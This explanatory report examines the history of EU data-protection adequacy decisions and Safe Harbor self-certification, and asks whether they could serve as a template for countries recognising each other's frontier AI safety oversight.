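# GDPR adequacy decisions as a template for recognizing equivalent foreign AI safety regimes

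## What an adequacy decision is, and what an AI version would do

An adequacy decision is a formal finding by the European Commission, the EU's executive body, that a foreign country protects personal data essentially as well as the EU does. Organisations in the EU may then send personal data to that country without arranging any further safeguard. Adequacy decisions date from a 1995 directive. By September 2026 they covered sixteen countries and territories and one international organisation, the European Patent Organisation, according to *Explaining data adequacy* (Rijo, 2026), a guide from the trade publication PPC Land. Governments now face a similar problem with artificial intelligence. Several of them regulate the safety of the most capable AI models, and the same few companies must comply with all their rules. Governments have no settled method for deciding whether another country's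 oversight is good enough, and the adequacy decision is a natural candidate for a template.

### One hospital, two transfers

A hospital in Lyon might hire a company in Japan to turn its doctors' dictated notes into structured patient records, and later a second company in Kenya to handle the overflow. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law since 2018, the hospital is the "controller" because it decides what the data is for, and both companies are "processors" because they handle personal data on its behalf.

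The hospital has duties before any data leaves France. It needs a lawful ground for using health records in this way and a contract with the processor, even if the processor is also in France. An adequacy decision doesn't change these duties. It settles only whether the data may be exported, which is a further requirement under Article 44 of the GDPR. Personal data may go to a third country, meaning any country outside the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), only under the conditions in one chapter of the law. *Transfers of personal data to third countries or international organisations*, from Luxembourg's data protection authority (CNPD), reproduces that chapter in full. The conditions are meant to keep the protection from weakening once the data has crossed the border.

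The hospital's task is fairly simple for Japan. Ireland's Data Protection Commission advises exporters in *Transfers of Personal Data to Third Countries or International Organisations* to check first whether an adequacy decision exists, and Japan has had one since January 2019. The hospital can send the records without asking any authority for permission, but it must check that the decision covers the recipient. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.1.2019* (2019) covers private businesses, and it treats a processor as bound by the same Japanese rules as the company that hired it. It excludes government bodies, as well as universities when they process data for academic study, so a Japanese university laboratory that wanted the same records for research would have fallen outside it. The EU and Japan have been working to extend the decision to both groups. By September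 2025 they had concluded their talks on academia and research and were still negotiating over the public sector, according to the European Commission's *Joint press statement by Commissioner Michael McGrath and TEZUKA Satoru* (2025).

The records are also subject to extra conditions in Japan. So that Japan would qualify for the decision, its regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, adopted Supplementary Rules that apply only to data sent from the EU under the decision. The Japanese company must use the records only for the purpose for which the hospital sent them. For as long as it holds them, it must also be able to identify them in its systems, for instance by tagging them or storing them in a separate database. To pass them to a firm in another country, it generally needs the patient's informed consent, a finding by the Japanese regulator that the other country's protection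 is equivalent to Japan's, or a binding arrangement with the recipient that secures the same level of protection.

Kenya has no adequacy decision yet. In November 2026 the EU and Kenya were still "advancing" towards one, according to the European Commission's *Joint press statement by Michael McGrath* (2026). Until there is one, the hospital has to provide the protection itself. It would probably sign standard contractual clauses, which are Commission-approved terms that bind the Kenyan company to EU-style duties. The patients must have enforceable rights and effective legal remedies. The hospital must also carry out a transfer impact assessment, its own study of whether Kenyan law would defeat the contract's protections.

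The GDPR has exceptions for particular situations. A hospital can transfer a patient's data if the patient explicitly consents after hearing about the risks, and it could send an unconscious patient's file to a clinic in Nairobi to save that patient's life. These exceptions suit occasional transfers, not a daily stream of dictated notes.

The records and the work are the same in both cases, but the cases differ in who examines the foreign law. The Commission examined Japan's law once on behalf of every exporter in Europe, while each exporter sending data to Kenya has to examine Kenyan law alone. A hospital's legal department is not well placed to judge how a foreign police force or intelligence service obtains data from companies.

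### Who decides, and by what standard

The Commission drafts the decision and adopts it after an opinion from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's data protection authorities, and a vote by representatives of the member states. The EDPB's opinions do not bind the Commission. The EDPB also continues to comment on decisions after adoption, and on 11 November 2026 it announced a statement on the first review of the decision for South Korea. The European Commission's *Adequacy decisions* explains that the European Parliament and the Council, where the member governments meet, can ask the Commission to amend or withdraw a decision if they think the Commission has exceeded its powers.

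National authorities supervise the exporters. If one of the Lyon patients complains about the transfer to Japan, the French authority handles the complaint and can investigate the hospital. It cannot set aside the Commission's decision, because only the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, can declare an EU decision invalid with final effect. The Court has struck down two adequacy decisions, both for the United States, in 2015 and 2020.

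The Commission must apply the standard of "essential equivalence", which means that foreign protection may differ from EU protection in form but must match it in substance. The Japan decision explains that a foreign country need not copy EU rules point by point and may use quite different means, so long as they work in practice. It also explains that the Commission judges the system as a whole, including supervision and enforcement as well as the wording of the statute. Article 45 of the GDPR requires the Commission to examine the country's law, including government access to data (by police or intelligence services) and redress, the route by which a person can complain and obtain a binding remedy. The Commission must also examine whether an independent authority really enforces the rules, and what international commitments the country has made.

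An example from Japan shows how the standard applies to a difference between two laws. In 2019 Japanese law gave people no right to see or correct data that a company planned to delete within six months. The exemption was there to reward companies for deleting data quickly, but a European patient whose file was short-lived would have lost important rights. The Commission accepted a fix in one of the Supplementary Rules, which removed the exemption for European data without requiring Japan to rewrite its statute.

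An adequacy judgement can become outdated. On 10 July 2026 Japan's parliament enacted a revision that lets businesses collect and share personal data without consent, provided they use it only for statistical analysis and AI development. The exemption covers medical history and criminal records and is due to take effect within two years of promulgation, according to a Jiji Press report, *Japan eases privacy rules to boost AI development* (Tuoi Tre News, 2026). Draft rules issued in October would make companies that use the exemption publish details of each data-sharing deal, and would bar contractors from using the data they handle for their own purposes, according to Rijo's *AI developers in Japan face web disclosures to train on data* (2026). That is somewhat reassuring for the Lyon hospital, whose processor is such a contractor. How far the exemption will apply to European records presumably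 depends on whether the Supplementary Rule on purpose continues to override it. The GDPR requires the Commission to monitor such developments and to amend, suspend or repeal a decision when a country's protection is no longer adequate.

### Findings, agreements, common rules and certificates

An adequacy decision is unilateral. The EU examines another country and reaches a conclusion, and the other country signs nothing that would oblige the EU to keep to it. The Commission calls its 2019 settlement with Japan a "mutual adequacy arrangement", but legally there are two separate findings. According to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2023), which reviews the Japan decision, Japan's regulator designated the EU as equivalent under Japan's own statute, so Japanese businesses can send data to Europe without first obtaining each person's consent to the transfer. *EU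 and Brazil Mutually Recognise Data Protection Standards* (Kanstinger, 2026) reports that Brazil and the EU likewise adopted corresponding decisions a day apart in January 2026. Either side can withdraw its own finding, and the Court of Justice could annul the EU's finding while the other side's remained in force.

Mutual recognition in the strict sense is an agreement between two jurisdictions to accept each other's rules, tests or certificates. The EU and Japan also have one for certain products, such as radio equipment. An approved Japanese laboratory can certify that a device meets European requirements, and the EU accepts the certificate. Japan does the same for European laboratories. Both sides have obligations, and a side that wants to leave has to follow the terms of the agreement. Each concedes little, because it keeps its own product rules and trusts the other only to test against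 them.

Harmonization removes the need for a comparison, because both places apply the same rules. In July 2018, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway added the GDPR to the agreement that ties them to the EU's internal market. The Lyon hospital can therefore use a processor in Oslo as it would one in Marseille, without anyone having to assess whether Norwegian law is adequate.

Certification covers a single company or product. The GDPR permits a transfer to a recipient that holds an approved certificate and has made binding commitments, even if the recipient's country has no adequacy decision. How well this protects the data depends largely on the quality of the scheme. The Cross-Border Privacy Rules, run by the Asia-Pacific forum APEC, certify companies in participating economies, including Japan, where only two companies were certified at the time of the Commission's adequacy decision. In that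 decision, the Commission refused to let Japanese companies pass European data onward on the basis of an APEC certificate. It objected that the certificate creates no binding relationship between the sender and the recipient, and that the scheme's standards are clearly lower, with no specific protection for sensitive data, for example.

Real arrangements can combine these types. The current adequacy decision on the United States is a unilateral finding, but it covers only American companies that have self-certified by publicly declaring that they follow a set of principles. A government agency can then enforce those principles against them. A European exporter has to check both the Commission's list of countries and a register of companies.

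### The same idea for frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models. Laws usually identify them by the amount of computation used to train them. The EU's AI Act sets a threshold of 10^25 arithmetic operations for its strictest duties on such models, and California's frontier AI law uses 10^26. Few companies train models on this scale, and those that do tend to release them in many countries at once.

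Each country where a developer operates can impose its own duties. Suppose a developer is based in country A and also sells its model in country B. Both countries require incident reports and a safety framework, which is a written plan for assessing and reducing severe risks from the model. Both require reports only for serious incidents, but they define "serious" differently and set different deadlines. The developer's staff then describe the same risks in two formats, and the second version probably adds little safety.

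If Country B exempted every developer that already answers to a regulator at home, it would be relying on some weak regimes. One country might require a safety framework but never check whether the developer follows it. Another might have good rules but no staff able to test a model. A blanket exemption would also give developers a reason to settle wherever oversight was weakest, and B's own population would bear part of the risk.

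An AI equivalence finding would fall between these two policies. Country B's authority would examine A's regime and, if it concluded that A already imposes and enforces comparable duties, would excuse A's developers only from specified duties under B's rules. For example, B might accept incident reports filed in A, on condition that A's regulator forwards them at once, but still insist on doing its own testing of the model before release. The finding would be a judgement about A's oversight and would not certify any model as safe, just as the Japan decision is a judgement about Japanese data protection and not about the company in the hospital's case.

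Relief of this kind would go further than an adequacy decision does, a difference that people comparing the two fields often overlook. The Japan decision means the hospital no longer has to arrange safeguards for the export, but it does not exempt Japanese companies from the GDPR. The decision expressly leaves the regulation's direct application unchanged, so a Japanese company that offers its services to people in the EU must still comply with the GDPR in full, however highly the Commission rates Japanese law. A foreign AI developer that sells its model in Europe is in the same position. Excusing it from European duties because its home authority enforces similar ones would give it an exemption that data protection law does not offer.

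The EU has no such procedure for frontier AI. The AI Act applies to foreign developers that place their models on the EU market, and it gives the Commission no power to exempt them on the ground that another government already supervises them well. Some American state legislatures have begun writing narrower clauses that let compliance with another jurisdiction's rules count as compliance with their own.

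Whether a fuller procedure would be worth building depends first on how well adequacy decisions have worked for data, where the Court has twice struck down the decision that the most commerce depended on. It also depends on whether the parts of the data procedure, from the standard of essential equivalence to the periodic reviews, would work for overseeing frontier AI.

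## 1995 to 2000: the first European test for foreign data protection law

The European Union restricted exports of personal data because a company could otherwise have avoided its rules by moving the data abroad. The EU's Data Protection Directive (1995) required member states to protect personal data by law and forbade them to block data flows to one another on privacy grounds. But the national laws applied mainly to companies that had an establishment in the EU or used equipment there. Without a limit on exports, a Paris retailer could have sold its customer files to a firm in a country with no privacy law, which could have used them in ways that were illegal in France.

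In 1998 the Article 29 Working Party, an advisory body of national data protection authorities that the EDPB later replaced, published *Transfers of personal data to third countries*, a guidance paper usually called WP 12. It distinguished two cases. A European company that hired a foreign contractor and kept control of the data remained liable under European law, but a foreign firm that bought the data for its own use was not subject to that law. In both cases, the European authority had no power to investigate abroad.

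The idea that sending data abroad could evade privacy law was already familiar, although the directive's preamble does not give evasion as the reason for the restriction. The OECD's 1980 privacy guidelines discouraged its members, mostly wealthy countries, from limiting data flows to one another, but made an exception where re-exporting data from a member country "would circumvent its domestic privacy legislation". *Implementing the EC Directive on Data Protection* (Ford 2003) quotes this passage. Its author, Peter Ford, was Australia's negotiator with the Commission and disagreed with much of what the Europeans built on this idea.

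### Articles 25 and 26

Article 25 of the directive allowed a transfer only if the receiving country ensured "an adequate level of protection". The directive did not define "adequate" but required an assessment of all the circumstances, including the type of data, the purpose and length of the processing, the final destination, and the legal and professional rules followed there.

No authority could examine every transfer in this way, so Article 25 also let the Commission make findings about whole countries. A positive finding could rest on a country's domestic law or its international commitments, and it bound every member state. If the Commission found a country's protection inadequate, member states had to block transfers of the same type, and the Commission had to negotiate with the country to remedy the problem. Most countries had neither kind of finding. The Article 29 Working Party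 stressed that these countries were not blacklisted, since the Commission might not have examined them.

Article 26 listed six exceptions for transfers to countries without adequate protection: consent, contracts with the person whose data was transferred, contracts in that person's interest, important public interests or legal claims, the protection of someone's life, and public registers.

The Working Party read the exceptions narrowly. In one of its hypothetical cases, a Portuguese man who uses a wheelchair books a flight on a foreign airline. The contract exception applies because the airline needs to know about the wheelchair for that flight. The exception does not cover keeping the information indefinitely to serve him better next time, which would require his consent.

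A member state could also authorize a transfer if the exporter supplied its own safeguards, for instance in a contract. Article 26 let the Commission approve standard contractual clauses for this purpose.

### What the authorities looked for

WP 12 appeared in July 1998, three months before the deadline for putting the directive into national law. It set out six principles that a foreign regime should normally contain:

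- The recipient uses the data only in ways compatible with the purpose of the transfer.
- The data is accurate, and there is no more of it than the purpose requires.
- People can find out who controls their data and why.
- The recipient takes security measures that match the risks.
- People can obtain a copy of their data, correct it and, in some situations, object to its use.
- The recipient passes the data on only to others who are subject to adequate rules.

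Some uses of data had to meet further requirements. Sensitive data, such as health records, needed additional safeguards. People had to be able to opt out of direct marketing at any time and to learn the logic behind an automated decision about them.

The last of the six principles dealt with a loophole. If a country had a good privacy law but no limits on data exports, a company could use it as a "staging post," in the Working Party's words, for sending data to a country with no protection.

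The Working Party insisted on looking at practice as well as text, because rules protect people only if organisations follow them. European countries relied on independent supervisory authorities to enforce the rules, but many other countries had none. The Working Party therefore set three goals for an enforcement system. It should deliver a good level of compliance and help individuals exercise their rights through independent investigation of complaints at a cost they could afford. When someone broke the rules, it should provide redress through an independent ruling, with compensation where appropriate.

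Even an industry's own code could count if it met these goals. The Working Party wanted to know, for example, whether a company could stay in business after the industry association had expelled it for breaking the code, because expulsion was probably a weak sanction if it could.

The test was flexible, in that the list of principles could grow or shrink with the risk of the transfer and a foreign government could reach the three goals by its own methods. This flexibility made the results harder to predict, because WP 12 did not explain how to weigh a failure on one point against strength on another.

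### Switzerland and Canada

Switzerland, which received one of the first adequacy decisions in 2000, was a fairly easy case. It had ratified Convention 108, the Council of Europe's 1981 data protection treaty, and WP 12 had advised that most transfers to a country that had done so could go ahead if the country also had proper enforcement and was the data's final destination. The European Commission noted in its decision that the treaty obliged Swiss authorities to help people living abroad see their data, correct it and go to court.

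Canada was more complicated because it is a federation, and its privacy law for business did not cover every organisation. The Working Party had foreseen this difficulty and recommended finding part of a country adequate when the whole would not qualify. At the end of 2001, the European Commission approved transfers only to recipients subject to Canada's federal private-sector privacy act.

### Australia and New Zealand

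Australia extended its privacy law to private companies in December 2000. One aim was to satisfy the EU, according to Greenleaf's *Private Sector Bill amendments ignore EU problems* (2000). As that title suggested, the law did not fully satisfy the EU. A month after it passed, the Article 29 Working Party of data protection authorities considered, in *Opinion 3/2001 on the level of protection of the Australian Privacy Amendment* (2001), that transfers to Australia would be adequate only with further safeguards. Ford responded in a paper for a Commission conference in 2002.

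| Australian rule | Objection by the Article 29 Working Party | Reply by Ford |
|---|---|---|
| Many businesses with a turnover of A$3 million or less were exempt | Exporters could not tell who was exempt, so they had to assume that any recipient might be | The law covered most businesses that dealt with Europe, and any that traded in personal data |
| Employee records were largely exempt | These records often contain sensitive data | Australian companies were not major employers of Europeans |
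| Companies could use data for any purpose "authorised by or under law" | The exception could empty the purpose limit of value | Such authorizations were almost always specific |
| A company that collected data for direct marketing could use it without first offering an opt-out | This could never be adequate | Marketers got one message, after which people could opt out |
| Extra limits on most sensitive data applied only when companies collected it | EU law also restricted its use and disclosure | Limits at the point of collection were enough |
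| The Privacy Commissioner could investigate complaints about access and correction only for Australian citizens and permanent residents | Europeans could not exercise these rights | The government accepted the point and would amend the law |

The opinion also objected to how Australia handled onward transfers. Australia's export rule protected only Australians, so a company could import European data and send it on to a country with no privacy law. The Working Party warned that if the EU recognized Australia as adequate, companies could use this route to "circumvent the EU Directive". Ford replied that the promised amendment would deal with this too.

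The opinion on Australia was only advice, though the case is usually described as a refusal. The Commission never formally found Australian protection inadequate, which would have obliged member states to block transfers. It also never adopted a positive decision, and Australia was still not among the fifteen approved jurisdictions listed in *Cross-Border 'Data Adequacy' Frameworks under GATS Article VII* (Saluste, 2025).

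New Zealand did better, receiving a favourable opinion from the Working Party in April 2011 and the Commission's approval on 19 December 2012. Maarja Saluste, a legal scholar at the European University Institute, compares the two countries in *Adequacy decisions: an opportunity for regulatory cooperation on data protection?* (2021). The comparison is useful because New Zealand's law had weaknesses too. The Working Party still wanted stronger rules on direct marketing and continued oversight of onward transfers, according to the IAPP (2011), a privacy professionals' association.

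Those two weaknesses therefore cannot have been enough on their own to rule out a finding of adequacy. The Working Party doubted that New Zealand's regulator would even hear about most onward transfers. But it was reassured by the regulator's power to prohibit a transfer, and by its own view that a small and distant country would have little business reason to send much European data elsewhere.

Australia probably went without approval because its law limited who had to obey it and who could invoke it. A European could not get the Australian regulator to investigate a refusal to correct a file, and the recipient of the file might be exempt altogether. The European Commission found that in New Zealand an independent commissioner supervised the law and any interested party could sue for compensation. The EU's data protection supervisor, the EDPS (2012), agreed that New Zealand's principles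 and exceptions were close to the directive's. Australia had promised by 2002 to open its remedies to foreigners but still received no approval, which suggests that the exemptions for small businesses and employee records also mattered. This is an inference, because the Working Party did not rank its objections and the Commission published nothing about its later talks with Australia.

The two opinions were also ten years apart. Privacy Laws & Business' *EU declares that New Zealand's Privacy Act is 'adequate'* describes more than a decade of studies that identified parts of the law that needed amending. It also describes the Working Party as becoming "increasingly pragmatic". Greenleaf, whom Saluste cites, thought the Working Party had been eager to approve New Zealand.

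### Complaints about the procedure

Saluste's main criticism is that outsiders could not see how the Europeans reached these results. Neither the legislation nor the Commission's website explained how a country should apply or how the Commission would assess it. The public could read the Working Party's opinion and any final decision, but not the academic studies the Commission had ordered. Sometimes the Commission gave no explanation at all. For instance, it never acted on the Working Party's 2012 approval of Monaco.

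The Working Party's opinions were uneven. For New Zealand, it had a law professor's report and considered local court cases, while its Australian opinion mentions neither. It gave New Zealand credit for following the OECD guidelines but cited the same guidelines against Australia on two points. It also counted New Zealand's small market of 4.3 million people in its favour, reasoning that news of bad practice would spread quickly. Saluste calls this argument rather arbitrary. The argument fits WP 12's emphasis on practice and risk, but Ford's similar point that few Europeans worked for Australian companies seems to have done Australia little good.

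Some of the criticism goes too far. The Article 29 Working Party cited WP 12 in its Australian opinion, on direct marketing, although Saluste writes that the opinion contains no reference to it. The basic criteria had been public since 1998, with worked examples, so a government could find out what the Europeans would examine, but could not easily tell which failures they would tolerate. Saluste does not claim that either result was wrong.

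The Commission explained little in its public replies. Ford, who thought that the EU had treated Australia more strictly than the United States, reports that the Commission "vigorously rejected" the charge of inconsistency, but does not say on what grounds. When India asked about the procedure at the World Trade Organization in 2004, the EU answered that the Commission assessed a country at that country's request, in cooperation with the Working Party and the member states, but did not explain the method. The Commission had accepted in its Swiss decision that it must not discriminate arbitrarily between countries "where like conditions prevail", but without a published method it was difficult to check whether the Commission had complied.

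Ford also objected that the Europeans judged foreign practice more severely than their own. He cited an American lawyer's account of an EU company that handled sensitive consumer data every day and had no privacy policy. One anecdote is weak evidence about compliance across Europe, but WP 12 offered no measure of European practice, which a test of foreign practice needs for comparison.

### The American problem

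The United States did not fit the test, but it was too important a trading partner to leave without a solution. It had no single privacy regulator and no general privacy statute, so the Canadian solution of approving everyone subject to one broad statute was not available. WP 12 mentions separate federal laws on credit reports and video rental records, and notes that rules also differed between the states.

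A hypothetical case in WP 12 shows how a transfer to the United States might have fared. A British credit agency sends a customer's file to its sister company in "Country A", a rich federation with a credit-reporting law and a "litigation culture". The law gives people good rights to see and correct their files, but it permits some marketing uses without an opt-out and places no limits on onward transfers. A public agency takes complaints but need not investigate them all. The company has a privacy policy that fills a few gaps, but nobody outside the company can enforce it. The Article 29 Working Party concluded that protection was inadequate.

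It also suggested two remedies. Country A could add the missing principles to its law, or it could make the company's promises enforceable, for example by letting a public agency prosecute companies that broke their own published policies. The second remedy required no new privacy statute. By 1999 the Commission and the US Department of Commerce were negotiating a similar arrangement, called Safe Harbor. The authorities followed the talks uneasily. That December, the Article 29 Working Party's *Opinion 7/99* (1999) reaffirmed that the method in WP 12 applied to any third country.

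## From 2000: American companies certify their own compliance

On 26 July 2000 the Commission approved transfers to the United States, but only to companies that joined Safe Harbor by publicly promising to follow privacy principles from the US Department of Commerce. It did not find American law as a whole adequate. Joining was voluntary, but the principles were binding on companies that joined. A public agency would enforce their promises, as the Working Party had suggested for "Country A".

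The agency was the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law across much of American business. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". If a retailer's website promises that customers may see their files and the retailer then refuses a French customer's request, the FTC can treat the broken promise as deception. But the FTC had no authority to enforce the principles against a company that had never publicly committed to them, according to the European Commission's *The implementation of Commission Decision 520/2000/EC* (2004), a review of the scheme's early years.

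This legal basis also limits participation to companies under the jurisdiction of the FTC or the Department of Transportation, so banks and telecommunications companies could not join Safe Harbor.

The scheme has had three versions. Privacy Shield replaced Safe Harbor in 2016, and the Data Privacy Framework followed in 2023, each after the Court of Justice struck down the previous version in a case about government access to data. The requirements for companies changed much less. Companies in Privacy Shield that wanted to join the new framework had three months to update their privacy policies, according to a letter from the International Trade Administration, the part of the Commerce Department that runs the scheme.

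### How a company joins

Suppose a hotel chain in Chicago wants guest bookings and staff records from its hotels in Spain. It must first write a privacy policy that commits it to the principles, which resemble the Working Party's list from 1998. For example, the chain generally needs a guest's express consent before using health information, such as a note about a disability, for a new purpose. A contractor that handles the data for the chain must also agree to the same level of protection. These duties appear in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision EU 2023/1795* (2023), the adequacy decision for the current framework.

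The chain then chooses an independent body to hear complaints. For guest data, it can pick either a private dispute-resolution service or a panel of EU data protection authorities, but for staff records it must accept the panel.

Next, the chain files an application and a draft of the policy with the Commerce Department. According to the European Commission's *The first periodic review of the functioning of the adequacy decision* (2024), an official checks the draft against the requirements and asks the private complaint body whether the chain has registered, or confirms that it has paid the panel's fee. Where necessary, the official also checks that the FTC or the Department of Transportation has jurisdiction. The chain may then publish its policy, and the department adds the chain to a public list. The Spanish hotels can rely on the adequacy decision from the date of listing.

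The chain must renew its certification every year. The department sends reminders a month, two weeks and one day before the deadline, and moves companies that miss it to a list of inactive participants. A company that leaves is still bound by its promise about data it has already received. It must return or delete the data, keep applying the principles and confirm every year that it does, or protect the data by another method, such as standard contractual clauses.

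Joining Safe Harbor took less effort. A corporate officer could send the Commerce Department a letter describing the company's policy. The department spent one business day reviewing each filing, according to a 2004 academic study quoted in the World Privacy Forum's *Commerce and International Privacy Activities*, a critical history of the scheme. In its *Safe Harbor Overview*, the department advertised the scheme to companies as simple and cheap, and listed as a benefit that American forums would hear most claims by Europeans against American members.

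| Version | Checks by the Commerce Department | Complaint routes | Arbitration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Harbor (2000) | Short review of each filing; from 2009, a review of the privacy policy at each renewal | The company, then a private body (some charged fees) or the panel of EU authorities | No common scheme |
| Privacy Shield (2016) | Added fuller checks before listing and searches for false claims | Added a 45-day limit for the company's reply and made the private bodies free to use | Added binding arbitration as a last resort |
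| Data Privacy Framework (2023) | Kept these checks; the department was developing automated ones in 2024 | Kept these routes | Kept, with a new list of eleven arbitrators |

Safe Harbor grew from 401 member companies in November 2003 to 3,246 in September 2013. Privacy Shield attracted 2,400 companies in its first year, and the Data Privacy Framework attracted more than 2,800. *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026) reports that the current framework had more than 3,700 participants by November 2026. About 60 per cent of Safe Harbor members in 2013 had 250 employees or fewer, and in 2024 the Commerce Department classed 70 per cent of Data Privacy Framework members as small or medium-sized.

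### The complaint ladder

A guest in Seville who believes the chain has sold her booking history would normally complain first to the chain, which has 45 days to answer. If the answer doesn't satisfy her, she can complain for free to the body named in its privacy policy. When that body is the panel of EU authorities, it has 60 days to give advice that binds the company. If these routes fail, she can demand binding arbitration.

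Duball reports that Alex Greenstein, who directs the framework at the Commerce Department, told a conference in November 2026 that a complaint would reach the FTC only if the company left it unresolved at every earlier stage. The FTC can also open a case on its own initiative, and the department and Europe's data protection authorities can refer companies to it.

The cost of arbitration was a serious obstacle at first. In *The US Safe Harbor* (2008), Chris Connolly, a director of the Australian consultancy Galexia, found 209 companies that had chosen one of two commercial arbitration services. One of the services charged between $120 and $1,200 an hour, with a four-hour minimum, plus an administration fee. No company in his study disclosed the full costs in its privacy policy. By 2013 the Commerce Department had persuaded the more expensive service to offer a flat fee of $200, which was still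 a lot for a guest who wanted to know what data a hotel held about them.

Few Europeans have used these complaint procedures, even though there are no fees. In the current framework's first year, BBB National Programs, one of the private bodies, received 87 complaints from people in the EU and found two eligible. It closed both because the complainants stopped replying. Another, VeraSafe, received 26 complaints, found six eligible, and had resolved two of those by the time of the review. The panel of EU authorities received no complaints, and nobody asked for arbitration.

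In 2004 the Commission thought that the absence of complaints might give some indication of compliance. By 2013 it had decided that no conclusion could be drawn from it, and in 2024 it suggested that people might not know their rights. The last explanation is the most plausible, because a guest in Seville probably does not know that her booking has gone to Chicago and may see no sign if it is misused there.

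### Early reviews of the promises

Since complaints revealed so little, most of the evidence on compliance comes from people who read privacy policies. The first review appeared in February 2002 and drew on a study that the Commission had ordered the year before. Probably fewer than a hundred companies were members then, judging by how many joined in 2002 and 2003. The study examined members' public certifications and policies and found shortcomings in "virtually every single adherent", as the World Privacy Forum quotes it. Some companies had certified a policy that didn't exist or that the public couldn't see. The Commission itself concluded, more mildly, that a "substantial number" of members were less transparent than it had expected.

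The 2004 review covered a random sample of 10 per cent of members, or about forty companies. A substantial minority had no visible policy, and the European Commission found that relatively few policies reflected all seven of Safe Harbor's principles. Some policies gave people no choice about disclosure to third parties, and a significant number did not mention people's right to see their data.

Some of these failures were partly the administrators' fault. The rules required companies that chose the panel of EU authorities to state that they would follow its advice. Almost none of those in the sample did, but the Commerce Department's online form had no box for this commitment. The academics who did the underlying study thought confusion explained many of the defects better than bad faith did.

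They also noticed that clearer promises exposed a company to more liability, because a precise promise is easier to break. A lawyer drafting a policy for a Safe Harbor member therefore had a good reason to keep it vague.

### Connolly's study of the whole list

The Commission had studied a sample of companies, but Connolly set out to check them all. He downloaded the Safe Harbor list on 17 October 2008, removed duplicate and lapsed entries, and looked for each remaining company's privacy policy. He then tested the policies against only one of the seven principles, enforcement and dispute resolution, and some basic conditions, such as whether the policy mentioned Safe Harbor.

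| Test | Companies remaining |
|---|---|
| Entries on the list | 1,597 |
| Relevant, current members, counted once | 1,109 |
| Privacy policy on the website not missing or broken | 1,052 |
| Policy mentions Safe Harbor | 925 |
| Policy gives information on the complaint body | 646 |
| Complaint body affordable | 539 |
| Complaint body and privacy programme exist, and claimed memberships are genuine | 505 |
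| Policy available without a password or a request | 354 |
| No misleading seal or claim of official certification | 348 |

The study's most often repeated finding is that only 348 of 1,597 organisations passed. A fairer figure is the 31 per cent pass rate among the 1,109 current members, since companies whose certification had lapsed were no longer claiming the benefit of the list. Even this figure depends on some strict choices. The study excluded 151 companies because reading their privacy policies required a password or a request. Some of them may have certified only staff records, for which a policy on an internal network might seem sufficient. The Commission had said in 2004 that it was not, so Connolly was applying the official reading. The current framework is more lenient and lets companies make a policy on staff data available only to staff.

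The study also found failures that are harder to excuse. The policies of 279 companies gave no information about the complaint body they had selected, so customers had no obvious place to complain. One company's entire policy was a sentence claiming that its privacy measures exceeded the Safe Harbor requirements.

Connolly also found 206 organisations that claimed on their websites to be members when they were not. More than half of the claims were over a year out of date. Private certification did little to prevent this, since 36 of the 206 held a current Safe Harbor accreditation from a commercial privacy programme.

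### What an audit of a list can establish

An audit like Connolly's can show whether a company's certification is current, whether it has published the required promises and whether its complaint body exists. These are formal matters, but the FTC's power depends on the published promise, so a missing policy leaves a gap in protection. Such an audit is also cheap and repeatable, and another researcher can check the results.

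Connolly's 31 per cent does not measure how many members treated Europeans' data properly, because a company with a perfect policy might still sell its customer files, and one with a broken link might handle them carefully. It also doesn't measure full compliance on paper, because he did not test the other six principles. He thought it unlikely that many of the 348 would have met them all.

An auditor needs access to a company's records, systems and staff to observe its conduct. The Commission audited no American company for its 2004 review, because audits are expensive and it had no power to compel a company to accept one. Similarly, an outsider who reads an AI developer's published safety framework can learn whether the developer has promised to test a model for dangerous abilities before release, but not whether its staff ran the tests properly.

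### Closer checks by 2013

By 2013 the Commerce Department was examining applications more carefully. It asked 56 per cent of first-time applicants to improve their policies or applications in the first eight and a half months of that year, up from 18 per cent in 2010. The share it never admitted to the list rose from 6 to 12 per cent. These figures come from the European Commission's *The Functioning of the Safe Harbour from the Perspective of EU Citizens* (2013), published after revelations about American surveillance.

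Once a company was on the list, the department still did little to check it. It had removed 323 companies by December 2011, mostly because they had closed, merged or asked to leave. None seems to have been removed because the department found a compliance problem. The department acknowledged that up to 10 per cent of certified companies might not have posted a policy with the required Safe Harbor statement.

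Galexia repeated its count of false claims in 2013 and found 427, about twice as many as in 2008. The number of current members had almost tripled, so false claims had become less common relative to membership. In evidence to the European Parliament that year, Galexia (2013) said that compliance and enforcement had improved somewhat but that non-compliance was still high.

The Commission made thirteen recommendations. The most important for compliance was that the authorities should investigate a percentage of certified companies without waiting for a complaint, and look beyond the formal requirements.

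### Cases brought by the FTC

The FTC received no complaints about Safe Harbor in the scheme's first ten years. It eventually began looking for violations in every privacy investigation it opened, and completed ten enforcement actions between 2009 and 2012, seven of them in 2009. Most were against companies that had joined, failed to renew and still called themselves members. In one of the 2009 cases, the FTC shut down a California website that had falsely claimed to be registered while using fraudulent practices against European shoppers.

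The settlements with Google, Facebook and Myspace went further, prohibiting the companies from misrepresenting their privacy practices and requiring comprehensive privacy programmes, with audits for twenty years. A consent order gives the FTC more power than the company's original promise did, because a company that violates the order faces financial penalties. In 2012 Google agreed to pay $22.5 million to settle allegations that it had violated one.

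The FTC's ten cases were few compared with the 206 false claims that Connolly had documented in 2008 using little more than a web browser. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the FTC has to prove a case and can choose to pursue the companies with the most customers. But a small company that let its certification lapse could reasonably have expected to go unpunished.

Under the current *EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework Principles*, a company that still claims to participate after its removal from the list may face enforcement action. When the Commission reviewed the framework in October 2024, the FTC was investigating several certified companies but had not yet issued any decisions under it. The FTC had received a handful of complaints that mentioned the framework, but most concerned companies that were not active participants. The FTC retains its enforcement powers, although its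 commissioners have since lost their protection against dismissal by the president (Sullivan, 2026, *Why the EDPB's Letter May Ultimately Strengthen, Not Weaken*).

### Unchecked promises and enforceable duties

Critics of self-certification argue that Europe accepted promises that hardly anyone checked. The World Privacy Forum found no evidence that the Commerce Department made substantive efforts to monitor compliance. The Commission's approval relied on the department's list of self-certified companies, but the Forum points to a disclaimer on the department's website that the department "makes no representations to the adequacy of any organization's privacy policy".

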